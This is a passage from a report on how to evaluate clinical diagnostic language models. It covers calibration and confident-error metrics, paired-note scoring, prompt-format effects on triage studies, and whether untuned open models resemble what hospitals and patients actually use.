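$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_m\tfrac{|B_m|}{n}(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{reliability error}}-\underbrace{\sum_m\tfrac{|B_m|}{n}(\text{acc}_m-\text{acc})^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})$$

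The split is exact when all the answers in a bin have the same confidence. The last term is 0.21 for both models because it depends only on accuracy. Model A adds a reliability error of 0.04 and has no resolution. Model B has no reliability error and subtracts a resolution of 0.06. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, the ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.043 for agreement between repeated answers, a gap too small to show which is better calibrated. But the agreement measure had more than twice the resolution, a difference that ECEs alone would not show. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from partly different questions.

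The confident error rate is the simplest of these measures. It is the share of all cases that the model gets wrong with a confidence at or above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{CER}_\tau=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{y_i=0 \text{ and } c_i\ge\tau\}$$

At a threshold of 0.8, the rate of confident errors is 0.30 for Model A and 0.06 for Model B. Model B's six confident errors are 6% of all its answers but 10% of its confident ones, and the 10% is the risk a doctor takes each time she accepts an answer given with 90% confidence. The exact cut-off also matters, because models often give round numbers. Tahermazandarani and colleagues define the rate with confidence of at least 0.8 in their formula but greater than 0.8 in their results, so wrong answers at exactly 80% count only under the formula.

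Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, avoid a threshold by weighting each error by $1/(1-c_i)$ and dividing the total by $n$. An error at 90% confidence counts as 10, and one at 40% as about 1.7. A calibrated model should score about 1. Model B scores exactly 1 and Model A scores 3, so a calibrated model would need 300 notes to make as many errors at 90% as Model A makes in 100. However, a single error at 100% confidence makes the score infinite, and language models do state 100% confidence.

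The abstention rate is the share of cases in which the model declines to give a diagnosis. It should be reported with the accuracy on the cases the model does answer, because a model that always declined would make no confident errors but would be useless. If Model B declined whenever its confidence was 40%, its abstention rate would be 0.40 and its accuracy on the remaining notes would rise to 0.90, but it would lose 16 correct diagnoses. A confidence cutoff would make Model A answer either every note or none.

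In the test where Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the correct option, the abstention and hallucination rates should add up to 1, but Llama 3's published rates add up to only 0.954. Its confident error rate (0.828) is also higher than its hallucination rate (0.798). The missing replies were probably unreadable, and most of them seem to have been counted as confident errors.

### Why ECE is not the rate of confident errors

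A third model makes the difference plain. Model C gets the same 70 notes right and gives a confidence of 50% every time.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90% on all notes | 90% on 60, 40% on 40 | 50% on all notes |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Confident error rate (threshold 0.8) | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0 |

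Models A and C have the same accuracy, ECE, AUROC and Brier score. Model A makes 30 confident errors and Model C makes none.

ECE does not measure the rate of confident errors, although Boie and colleagues write that an ECE of 0.10 translates into confidently wrong recommendations "at a rate of at least one in ten decisions". If Model A gave 80% on every note instead of 90%, its ECE would be 0.10 and it would make 30 confident errors in 100. If it gave 60% on every note, its ECE would still be 0.10 but it would make no confident errors, so one in ten is not a minimum. A low ECE doesn't rule out confident errors either, since Model B makes six with an ECE of 0.

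Their reading holds under two conditions: the model is overconfident in every bin, and all its answers are above the threshold. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the share of wrong answers in a bin, $1-\text{acc}$, is at least as large as the gap $\text{conf}-\text{acc}$. Model A meets both conditions. Its rate of 0.30 is the 0.20 gap plus the 0.10 that a calibrated model would get wrong at 90% confidence. Some of the models that Boie and colleagues tested may come close to meeting them. Gemini 2.5 got 9.6% of its answers wrong and had an average ECE of 0.094, which would fit a model that was nearly certain of everything. In other data the two measures differ widely. For GPT-5 with the correct option removed, Tahermazandarani and colleagues report an ECE of 0.600 but a confident error rate of 0.186, because most of its wrong answers had a confidence below 0.8.

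ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence the same, though they cause different harms. A doctor may act on Model A's mistakes, whereas with Model C she wastes time rechecking diagnoses that were mostly right. Average confidence minus accuracy distinguishes the two, with a positive value for overconfidence and a negative one for underconfidence. It is +0.20 for Model A and −0.20 for Model C. Tahermazandarani and colleagues found a slightly negative value, −0.019, for GPT-5 on unaltered questions.

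Readers can also use the gap to quickly check published figures. ECE can never be smaller than the gap, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the gap but not in ECE. For GPT-4o on the same questions, the paper reports a gap of 0.125 and an ECE of 0.119. These figures can't both be right if they come from the same answers, though the discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion.

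### Bins and small samples

ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins. Suppose a model states 81% confidence on 50 notes and gets 45 right, then states 89% on another 50 and gets 40 right. Its confidence is higher on the notes where it does worse. But if one bin runs from 80% to 90%, the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin are both 85%, so the ECE is 0. With narrower bins that separate the two groups, the ECE is 0.09.

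No choice of bins solves this in general. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, prove that no method can estimate the true ECE reliably for every possible pattern of errors, however large the sample. The proof assumes that confidence can take any value within some interval, which is roughly true of token probabilities. Stated confidence is easier to handle. If a model only ever gives 80, 85, 90 or 95, the researcher can avoid choosing bins by giving each number its own.

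The sample still has to be large enough. By chance, the measured accuracy in each bin falls a little above or below its true value, and these deviations add up instead of cancelling because ECE counts both directions as error. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model, drew 200 answers at a time and sorted them into 15 bins of equal width. The usual formula consistently gave a large calibration error, although the true error was zero. Using bins with equal numbers of answers reduced this bias.

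Suppose Model B's true accuracy is exactly 90% at its higher confidence and 40% at its lower. On a fresh set of 100 notes, with 60 at the higher confidence and 40 at the lower, it would rarely get exactly 54 and 16 right again, and its ECE would average about 0.04 by chance alone. Boie and colleagues calculated ECE on 100 questions per specialty. Their best specialty averaged 0.041 across the models, which could be almost entirely due to chance. Their worst averaged 0.141, which is probably a real failure of calibration.

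Confident error rates don't have this upward bias, but they are just as uncertain in small samples. Six confident errors in 100 notes are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 13%.

### Scoring pairs of cases

None of these measures shows whether a model responds to the detail that decides a case. For example, the note about the young man with suspected appendicitis could have a second version that says he had his appendix removed years ago. A model that answers "appendicitis" for both versions would score 50% accuracy without having used that detail.

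The both-correct rate is the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, apply it to notes in which someone has planted a medical error. Each faulty note has a clean twin that differs by one sentence. The model reads one note at a time and answers whether it contains an error, and the researchers match up the answers afterwards. For $N$ pairs,

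$$\text{BCR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{\text{faulty note } i \text{ flagged and clean note } i \text{ cleared}\}$$

A pair counts only if the model flags the faulty note, so the rate can't be higher than the share of faulty notes it flags, which is its sensitivity. By the same argument, the rate can't be higher than its specificity:

$$\text{BCR}\le\min(\text{sensitivity},\text{specificity})$$

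F1 has no such limit. Consider a model that answers "error" to every note. It catches all the faulty notes, so its sensitivity is 1, and half its alarms are right, so its precision is ½. Its F1 is

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\frac12\cdot1}{\frac12+1}=\frac23$$

which could pass for a moderate result. Its specificity is 0, so its both-correct rate is 0 as well.

Tossing a coin for each note gets both notes in a pair right $\frac12\times\frac12=25\%$ of the time. A guesser that flags a share $q$ of notes at random scores $q(1-q)$, which is highest, at 25%, when $q=\frac12$. In a Japanese dataset where 190 of 295 notes contain an error, a guesser that flags notes at that rate scores 22.9%. The chance level is lower for diagnoses because there are more wrong answers to choose from. With four options per case, random guessing gets both cases right in one pair out of 16.

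For a model that isn't guessing, Zhang and Beheshti compare the both-correct rate with what its sensitivity and specificity would produce if its two answers in a pair were unrelated:

$$R=\frac{\text{BCR}}{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{specificity}}$$

They call $R$ the independence ratio. GPT-5 mini, for example, got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs, compared with the 47.1% expected if its results on the two notes were independent, a ratio of 0.90. A ratio below 1 means that the model tends to give both notes in a pair the same answer. This is unsurprising because the notes share all but one sentence, so a case that looks suspicious in one version will usually look suspicious in the other.

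This tendency also makes 25% a poor pass mark. Zhang and Beheshti treat a lower rate as worse than random discrimination, but a model can score below 25% and still discriminate better than chance. For example, a model might get both notes right in 20 pairs of 100, get both wrong in 5, and give the same answer to both notes in the other 75. When its answers differ, they are the right way round four times out of five, whereas random guessing would get both right and both wrong equally often. This model can tell the notes apart, but does so far too rarely to be relied on. The both-correct share minus the both-wrong share always equals sensitivity + specificity − 1, so this difference is worth reporting next to the both-correct rate.

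### Choosing a measure for a safety question

| Safety question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How often is the diagnosis wrong? | Accuracy |
| How many patients with this disease would the model miss? | Sensitivity, alongside specificity |
| Is a diagnosis given at 90% right nine times in ten? | Reliability diagram, with ECE and the signed gap as summaries |
| Would rechecking the least confident diagnoses catch the mistakes? | AUROC of confidence |
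| How often would a doctor see a wrong diagnosis with high confidence? | Confident error rate |
| Does the model decline when the note is insufficient? | Abstention rate on insufficient notes, alongside the rate on sufficient ones |
| Does the diagnosis change when the decisive detail changes? | Both-correct rate |

The Brier score isn't in the table because it combines the answers to several of these questions. It is useful for comparing models on the same cases, but one score on its own has no obvious clinical meaning.

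All these measures count every wrong diagnosis equally, though mistaking appendicitis for a stomach bug is far more dangerous than mistaking one harmless virus for another. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a radiologist label every answer option in 200 radiology questions by the harm it could do. They counted an answer as "dangerous overconfidence" if it was wrong, risky and held with a confidence of at least 0.80. They measured confidence by how consistently a model repeated its answer, not by asking for a number. Unlike an ordinary confident error rate, this measure leaves out harmless mistakes. Averaged over 34 models working from the question alone, 26.5% of answers were wrong, 12.0% were wrong in a way that could seriously harm a patient, and 8.0% met the definition of dangerous overconfidence.

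Van Calster and colleagues recommend going further and scoring the decision that follows from the prediction. Their preferred measure is net benefit, which subtracts false positives from true positives after weighting them by how much harm they do:

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here $t$ is the probability at which a doctor would act. At a threshold of 10%, one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary major operations. ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44 at that threshold, compared with 0.43 for performing the major operation on every woman. The model is therefore only slightly better there than having no model, even with a sensitivity of 0.95. Net benefit can't be calculated from zero-shot tests that require only the name of a disease, because they don't specify what anyone would do with the answer.

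## Why look for failures and not for the best score?

Some researchers use these measures to find out how well a system could do, so they adjust the prompt, the examples, the tools or the model's weights to raise accuracy. Others keep the set-up fixed and vary the cases to learn how the model goes wrong, on which patients, and whether its confidence gives any warning. This report calls the second kind of work a characterisation study, and many zero-shot diagnostic tests are at least partly that.

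### The same mistake as a baseline and as a finding

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) sought the best score in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a model starts with a two- or three-sentence summary, then asks questions and orders tests. A second model has the full case file and releases only the findings requested. With a short, plain prompt, OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly, with an average bill of $7,850 per patient.

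The Microsoft team then wrote a program that makes one model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another picks tests, a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches costs, and a fifth checks the output. With o3, one version of the panel got 79.9% of diagnoses right at about $2,400 per patient. Running several panels in parallel raised accuracy to 85.5% and the cost to $7,184. Across models from several developers, the panel improved accuracy by 11 percentage points on average.

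One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. With the plain prompt, o3 settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered poisons available inside a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser and got it right. Nori and colleagues use the plain-prompt run as a baseline to beat, but in a characterisation study its failure would be the finding. The next step would be to vary the case, perhaps by taking the antibiotics out of the record, to see why the model kept to its first explanation.

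Editing a patient's case can help raise a model's score or find its failures. You and colleagues built a system that edits a finding in the patient's record, such as by negating or removing it, and measures how the probability of the diagnosis shifts. Simulated specialists then use the shifts as evidence in a discussion. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B averaged 39.0% accuracy this way, 13.2 points more than with a zero-shot prompt to reason step by step. But in tests on common abdominal conditions where the diagnosis remained after the edit, its probability did not fall about a fifth of the time. Some edits strengthened a finding, so not all of these are faults. You and colleagues present this result as support for their method, whereas someone studying failures would start with the cases where the probability did not fall.

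Zhang and Beheshti, who ran their paired-note test on 15 open models, call their contribution diagnostic. They write that they "aim to characterize where and why pairwise discrimination fails", and say they are not ranking models for clinical use. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) likewise describes "testing behavior under perturbations, not just final answer selection". A diagnostic study can show that a model ignores a patient's surgical history without showing what inside the model causes this. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, also call their framework diagnostic, and say they do not claim to have found the root cause of the failures they sort.

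### Reasons for leaving the model untuned

The usual reason for giving every model the same prompt is fairness. Zhang and Beheshti write that comparing model families with different training requires "a common starting point", so they give every model the same prompts with no examples. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a single shared prompt "eliminates prompt engineering as a confounding variable".

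Giving every model the same prompt doesn't make the comparison fair, because a prompt can suit one model better than another. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of prompting six models on seven tests. One test asks for medical calculations from patient notes. With the standard plain prompt, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0%. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, o3 Mini scored 34.2% and Claude 35.3%. OpenAI had trained o3 Mini to reason before answering, whatever the prompt, so the plain prompt put only Claude at a disadvantage. Choosing the best prompt for each model changed the rankings on five of the seven tests. A shared prompt is a reasonable way to find out whether a fault is widespread, but it doesn't reliably show which model has it worst.

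Another reason to look for failures is that tuning can hide a fault without removing it. People who tune a system keep the changes that raise its score, and a fault that no test case triggers doesn't lower the score, so it stays. Nori and colleagues guarded against overfitting by setting aside the 56 newest cases until the design was final, and the gains held up on them. However, no patient in either set was healthy or had a harmless condition. A system that found serious disease in everyone would have done well on both sets, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives.

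There is less direct evidence for hidden faults. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a version fine-tuned on medical text. Each of the 40 cases had a clean version and one in which the patient contradicts the findings, for example by denying drinking when blood tests point to alcohol damage. Qwen3-8B reversed 9 of the 33 judgements it had got right on the clean versions, and the fine-tuned model reversed 14 of 28.

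Shen and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model's clean scores showed no sign of this. Their own counts suggest there was some sign, since the fine-tuned model got 28 of the 40 clean cases right and the original got 33. The difference between 9 in 33 and 14 in 28 could also be due to chance. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) similarly reports that medical fine-tuning of models that read medical images did not remove their sensitivity to prompt wording and sometimes made it worse. In four of Zhang and Beheshti's five matched comparisons, however, the medical version of a model had the higher both-correct rate. Tuning can evidently leave a fault in place or reduce it, and running the same failure test before and after would show which happened.

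Researchers also want to trace a changed answer to a change in the case. If two versions of a note differ only in whether the patient still has an appendix, and the model runs at temperature 0, then a different diagnosis must come from that edit. The edit's wording may be the cause rather than its meaning, so a careful study also makes an irrelevant edit of similar length. This is a good argument for freezing the set-up, but a tuned model can be frozen too, as Shen et al. did. A five-doctor panel is harder to trace because a wrong answer can start in any of its many intermediate replies. You et al. removed one component of their system at a time. Without case editing, its accuracy on 30 cases fell from 43.3% to 23.3%, or from 13 right answers to 7.

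Finally, averages can hide errors that follow a pattern. On Zhang and Beheshti's main English test set, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest both-correct rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%. They flagged about 95% of all notes as containing an error, which F1 rewards. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), where models interview simulated patients, high diagnostic accuracy hid missed steps. The best accuracy among 31 models was 90.7%, but no model passed more than 29.4% of the cases when passing also required asking every essential question and taking every required action. Averages can hide errors in tuned systems too, so this is a reason to examine the errors behind any score and has little to do with leaving models untuned.

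Of the arguments so far, only fairness and hidden faults favour an untuned model, and each does so only partly. Zhang and Beheshti add the practical argument that hospitals are unlikely to prepare solved examples, but whether this holds depends on how hospitals use these models.

### What a failure proves

One well-controlled failure refutes the claim that a model always takes account of a patient's surgical history. Suppose a researcher gives the model the note on the young man with abdominal pain, adds that surgeons removed his appendix years ago, and gets "appendicitis, confidence 90". The failure is well controlled if it recurs on a rerun, the program read the reply correctly, the answer key is sound, and the model handles the unaltered note properly.

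Whether it refutes "reliably" depends on how long the researcher had to look. If the model made this mistake once in 1,000 such notes, the chance of seeing at least one in a random sample of 20 would be

$$1-0.999^{20}\approx 0.02$$

so a failure that turned up within 20 notes would be strong evidence of a higher error rate. In 5,000 notes, one would expect five failures from the same fairly reliable model. A paper that prints a striking mistake should therefore say how many cases its authors searched to find it.

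The failure doesn't give the rate in practice either. If $w_k$ is the share of patients of type $k$ and $e_k$ is the model's error rate on them, then

$$\text{overall error rate}=\sum_k w_k e_k$$

Suppose the model is wrong on 40% of patients who deny drinking despite evidence that they do, and on 5% of everyone else. Its error rate is 22.5% in a test where half the patients are deniers, but 5.7% in a clinic where 2% are. A characterisation study can estimate the error rate $e_k$ for each type of patient it includes, but each type's share of patients, $w_k$, has to come from the clinic. For the same reason, a best score of 85.5% on very hard cases chosen by a journal does not predict accuracy in everyday general practice.

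A failure also doesn't show the best the model could do. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence, what a system can do under ideal conditions, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. They call the mistake of always reading a failed task as a missing ability "auxiliary oversight". In their example, researchers found that people beat language models at grammar in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had a zero-shot prompt. When another researcher, Lampinen, added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the point that a single success or failure doesn't settle whether a model has an ability.

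The gap can be large in diagnosis. On the emergency records used by Li and colleagues, every zero-shot model named exactly the right set of diagnoses for fewer than 4% of patients, while models trained further on the task did so for 32% to 36%. The gain probably comes partly from better medical judgement and partly from learning which conditions this hospital tends to record. The trained models' score is a lower bound on what is possible, because someone may find a better method.

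Competence matters to a developer who wants to know what to repair. But a hospital that plans to use the model exactly as tested needs to know about its performance, because patients don't benefit from an ability the model doesn't show in use.

### Is the prompt to blame?

Even a plain prompt reflects choices about its wording, the form of the answer, and whether the model may reason first or ask a question back. If a slightly different prompt would have removed the failure, the researcher has blamed the model for an effect of the prompt. A team seeking high accuracy will replace a bad prompt because it lowers its score, but a team looking for failures has an incentive to keep it because it produces more failures to report.

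Something close to this has happened. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patients needed. Their prompt required a one-letter answer, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and ruled out clarifying questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the original vignettes to six other models and varied the format. The emergency figure rests on four vignettes, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. On these, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the cases were rewritten in a patient's words, the models under-triaged 50% of the time with free-text answers and 21% with a required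 letter.

Every free-text "miss" was advice that the graders scored as C, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For one of the diabetes cases, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high, which no single letter captures. Fraile Navarro and colleagues concluded in an earlier version that the answer format caused the failures, not a lack of capability, but they have since withdrawn that stronger claim. The models generated new answers for each format, so part of the difference could be a real change in the advice. Over all 60 vignettes, accuracy varied only between 78.7% and 84.4%.

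One reply to the objection is to use several prompts. Zhang and Beheshti wrote two, one neutral and one with an instruction to prefer "no error" when in doubt, and ran each with two decoding methods. Under either prompt, at least 13 of the 15 models had a both-correct rate below 25%. Both prompts also require evidence and analysis before the verdict. This matters because step-by-step reasoning accounted for nearly all the improvement that Aali and colleagues found. It raised average scores from 61.4% to 66.2%, while more elaborate optimisation added about 0.1 points.

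Aali and colleagues also used the same 597 English notes. The best of their five prompting methods beat the standard prompt by only about 3 points on average. It didn't improve Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score at all, though Llama 3.3 70B was an exception and gained 9 points. This is fairly good evidence that bad prompting is not the main explanation, although they scored notes one at a time and not in pairs.

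Using several prompts doesn't protect against a flaw they all share, as four rewordings of a forced-letter prompt would. It also doesn't establish how well a model performs if the results vary widely. On another English test set, Llama 3.1 70B's both-correct rate ranged from 9.0% to 45.2% across Zhang and Beheshti's four configurations. The average of those four rates depends on the configurations at least as much as on the model.

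A few-shot arm addresses the objection that the request was unclear. If a model has seen five solved cases in the right format and still fails, it probably understood what the researcher wanted. An improvement is harder to interpret. You and colleagues think that examples helped some models on their vaguely labelled emergency cases by showing how vague an answer should be. MedGemma-4B reached 26.7% on those cases with solved examples and step-by-step reasoning, which equalled GPT-5-mini with the full panel of specialists. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 16.7% without examples to 14.0% with them, a difference of about two patients in 80. So a few-shot arm that changes nothing doesn't rule out a problem with the original prompt, since the model may be bad at learning from examples.

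Researchers can also run a stronger model on the same prompt. On Zhang and Beheshti's main English test set, GPT-5 mini had a both-correct rate of 42.3%, compared with 24.3% for the best open model, so the prompt doesn't make the task impossible. But strong models often succeed with prompts that cause weaker ones to fail. In Aali and colleagues' tests, the best prompting raised the average score of the small Qwen3 4B by 12.6 points and that of o3 Mini by 2.3.

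An asthma case from Fraile Navarro and colleagues' first experiment shows how a reference model can mislead. When the models had to answer with a letter, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the emergency department in all 25 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When Gemini could answer in its own words, it chose the emergency department all 25 times. Anyone using Claude as the reference would have wrongly concluded from the letter answers alone that the format was fine and that Gemini couldn't recognise the emergency.

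Some studies have none of these protections. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) used a zero-shot prompt to have three open models sort notes into fixed categories. On Hindi and Punjabi notes, the scores for one of them, Zephyr-7B, match those of a program that gives every note the same label. This is hardly a diagnostic error, because the model wasn't doing the task. But the paper and its companion, *Reliability-Oriented Multilingual Orthopedic Diagnosis*, limit their conclusions to zero-shot prompting with fixed labels, so the objection doesn't undermine them. The result is a reason for a clinic not to use this model with this prompt, but it shows very little about Zephyr's knowledge of orthopedics.

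A failure that persists across every prompt isn't necessarily the model's fault either. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' replication, most runs in all four formats failed one asthma vignette, which gave symptoms but no measurements. According to the answer key, this patient, who can still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, needs the emergency department at once, but the physician who audited the replies disagreed.

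## Is an untuned open model a fair stand-in for what clinics and patients use?

Zhang and Beheshti gave their 15 open models no solved examples, partly because they think clinics are unlikely to write any. They also note that a hospital can run such a model on its own computers, so patient records never reach an outside company. Both points suggest that an open model with a plain prompt is roughly what a hospital would use. But they also refer to "the closed models that dominate clinical deployment". If closed models do dominate, many of the failures found in open models may never affect a patient.

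A test can stand in for a real system to the extent that the two share the same model, prompt, patient information and kind of user. Someone who asks ChatGPT about chest pain gives no solved examples, just as in a zero-shot test. But that person isn't using an open model such as Llama 3, and no researcher has edited their description of the pain.

### Privacy rules and the MIMIC records

Many researchers test open models because of privacy rules. Hager and colleagues tested only Llama 2 and models derived from it. They left out ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's medical model Med-PaLM because the terms of use for MIMIC, the Boston hospital records they used, didn't allow them to send data to external APIs. Users of PhysioNet, the website that distributes MIMIC, sign a licence promising that they "will not share access to PhysioNet restricted data with anyone else", and pasting a record into ChatGPT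 sends a copy to OpenAI.

The ban still allowed some closed models. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) rules out ChatGPT and OpenAI's own interface but suggests four other services. One is Microsoft's Azure, which offers GPT models and lets researchers opt out of human review of their data. The notice is dated April 2023, but it also recommends Gemini, which Google released that December, so someone must have edited it later. It is therefore unclear whether Hager and colleagues could have used GPT-4 through Azure when they ran their tests.

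PhysioNet's current rule, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), strongly recommends running models locally. Researchers who use a cloud service must first verify that it doesn't keep the data, train on them or let employees read them. PhysioNet warns that even services with "zero data retention" may log or cache what they receive, and it doesn't vouch for any of them. Testing only open models on MIMIC is the simplest permitted route, but researchers may also use cloud services that meet these conditions.

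This licence doesn't govern how a hospital uses its own records. In the United States, HIPAA is the main law on that, and it allows a hospital to share records with a company under a suitable contract. Columbia University's medical centre approves the enterprise edition of Google's Gemini for sensitive data, but not the edition in the ordinary office package (CUIMC IT, *AI and Generative Technology Use at CUIMC*). Both run on Google's computers, so the difference is presumably in the terms. Doctors seem to make a similar distinction. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 71% were concerned about patient privacy with AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools that the institution provided.

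The privacy argument is stronger in China. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, surveyed hospitals that had installed DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, and found that all those that disclosed how they ran the model ran it locally. They attribute this partly to government policy and partly to the difficulty of removing identifying details from records. Chang, Xu and Wei (2025), neurosurgeons at a leading Beijing hospital, name privacy, cost and interpretability as the main obstacles to using language models in clinics, and think DeepSeek helps with these problems (*The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology*).

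### Same model

US hospitals mostly buy their AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals and found that 77% used generative AI in 2025. The figure for 2024 was 31.5%, according to Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. Of the hospitals that used it in 2025, 85% had tools from outside developers, 61% had tools from the company behind their electronic record system, and 29% had developed some themselves, with many using more than one source. Richwine and colleagues think the "self-developed" AI is mostly commercial models that hospitals have adapted, for example with their own prompts.

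These figures suggest that few US hospitals download a model and use it unmodified. They don't confirm that closed models dominate, because they don't separate open models from closed ones, and a vendor can build a product on open weights.

Hospitals most commonly used AI to write up consultations from a recording (73%), not to diagnose patients. About 54% used AI for clinical decision support, but this includes older predictive tools as well as language models. In the American Medical Association survey, 17% of physicians used AI to help with diagnosis in early 2026, while 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care.

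Open models are much more prominent in Chinese hospitals. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and social media accounts of China's top 100 hospitals and found 58 DeepSeek installations at 48 of them. The first dated from 10 February 2025, less than a month after the release date they give for DeepSeek. A month later there were 37. Helping with diagnosis was a stated purpose of 35 of the 58. At least 37 of the 58 were private installations, and the other hospitals didn't disclose the type.

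The hospitals published very little about how well these systems work. They mentioned a check before launch for 21 of the 58 installations and gave results for 13, but never described the method. Jiang and colleagues found 27 published studies of DeepSeek on clinical cases, but none tested a system installed at one of these hospitals. A stand-in is therefore most needed in China, where hospitals use open models for diagnosis and there is almost no direct evidence of how well they work.

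The stand-in would have to be a fairly large model, though. Six of the top 20 hospitals in Lv and colleagues' survey named the size of their DeepSeek model. Five ran the full version, which has 671 billion weights, and one ran a version with 32 billion. Of ten early adopters outside that group, two ran the full version, three ran a version with 70 billion weights, four ran the 32-billion version, and one ran both smaller versions. Cost probably explains much of this variation, since Lv and colleagues estimate that the 32-billion version costs 100,000 to 300,000 yuan a year and the full version at least 2 million.

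By comparison, the two open models that Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested in August 2026 had 8 billion and 7 billion weights. Some hospitals may run models that small, but neither Chinese survey would have found them unless they were versions of DeepSeek. Zhang and Beheshti's models go up to 70 billion weights and so include the sizes that the smaller Chinese hospitals chose. (DeepSeek made its 70-billion version by training a Llama model on R1's answers, so it is a close relative of the Llama 3.1 70B in their test.)

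Compression is probably a smaller problem than size. Lv and colleagues list a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory for the 32-billion-parameter version. The uncompressed model would take up 64 gigabytes, so it fits on that card only if it is compressed to fewer than six bits per weight. A hospital that followed this list would run a heavily compressed model, so Tahermazandarani and colleagues' use of four-bit weights is fairly realistic, even if their choice of models isn't.

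Those models were also more than two years old when the study appeared. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and Mistral released version 0.3 of Mistral 7B a month later. Better models were available for similar hardware. In *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support*, Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and designed for a card with 16 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as the card in Tahermazandarani and colleagues' study. Munim and colleagues also tested newer open models, such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, the best of which came close to GPT-5.1 on radiology cases.

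The August study by Tahermazandarani and colleagues can't fairly be faulted for omitting later releases. They must have run their experiments months before 6 and 7 October 2026, when Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B for *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. At four bits per weight, the Qwen model would take up about 13.5 gigabytes, so a clinic with one modest graphics card might just be able to run it today.

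Studies of closed models also often use old ones. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* (2026), a review of 41 studies published by October 2025, found that 24 had used GPT-4 and 16 had used GPT-3.5, both more than two years old by then. All 41 studies started with models as released, and only about a third went on to test fine-tuned versions. Untuned models are therefore normal in this research, though they may not be in clinics.

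The rate of confident errors differs greatly between models. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested models with the same prompt and the same 500 unaltered questions, and found that the rate of wrong answers given with high confidence was 3.4% for GPT-5, 22.2% for Llama 3 and 49.8% for Mistral. Using Mistral as a stand-in for GPT-5 would overestimate this risk almost fifteenfold.

Patients mostly seem to use closed models rather than open ones such as Mistral 7B. Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults in June whether they ever used a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", all closed products, and 51% said yes. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by a US health policy organisation, 32% had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. A later poll by KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for this purpose at least monthly,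 up from 17% two years earlier. None of these polls counted users of each model.

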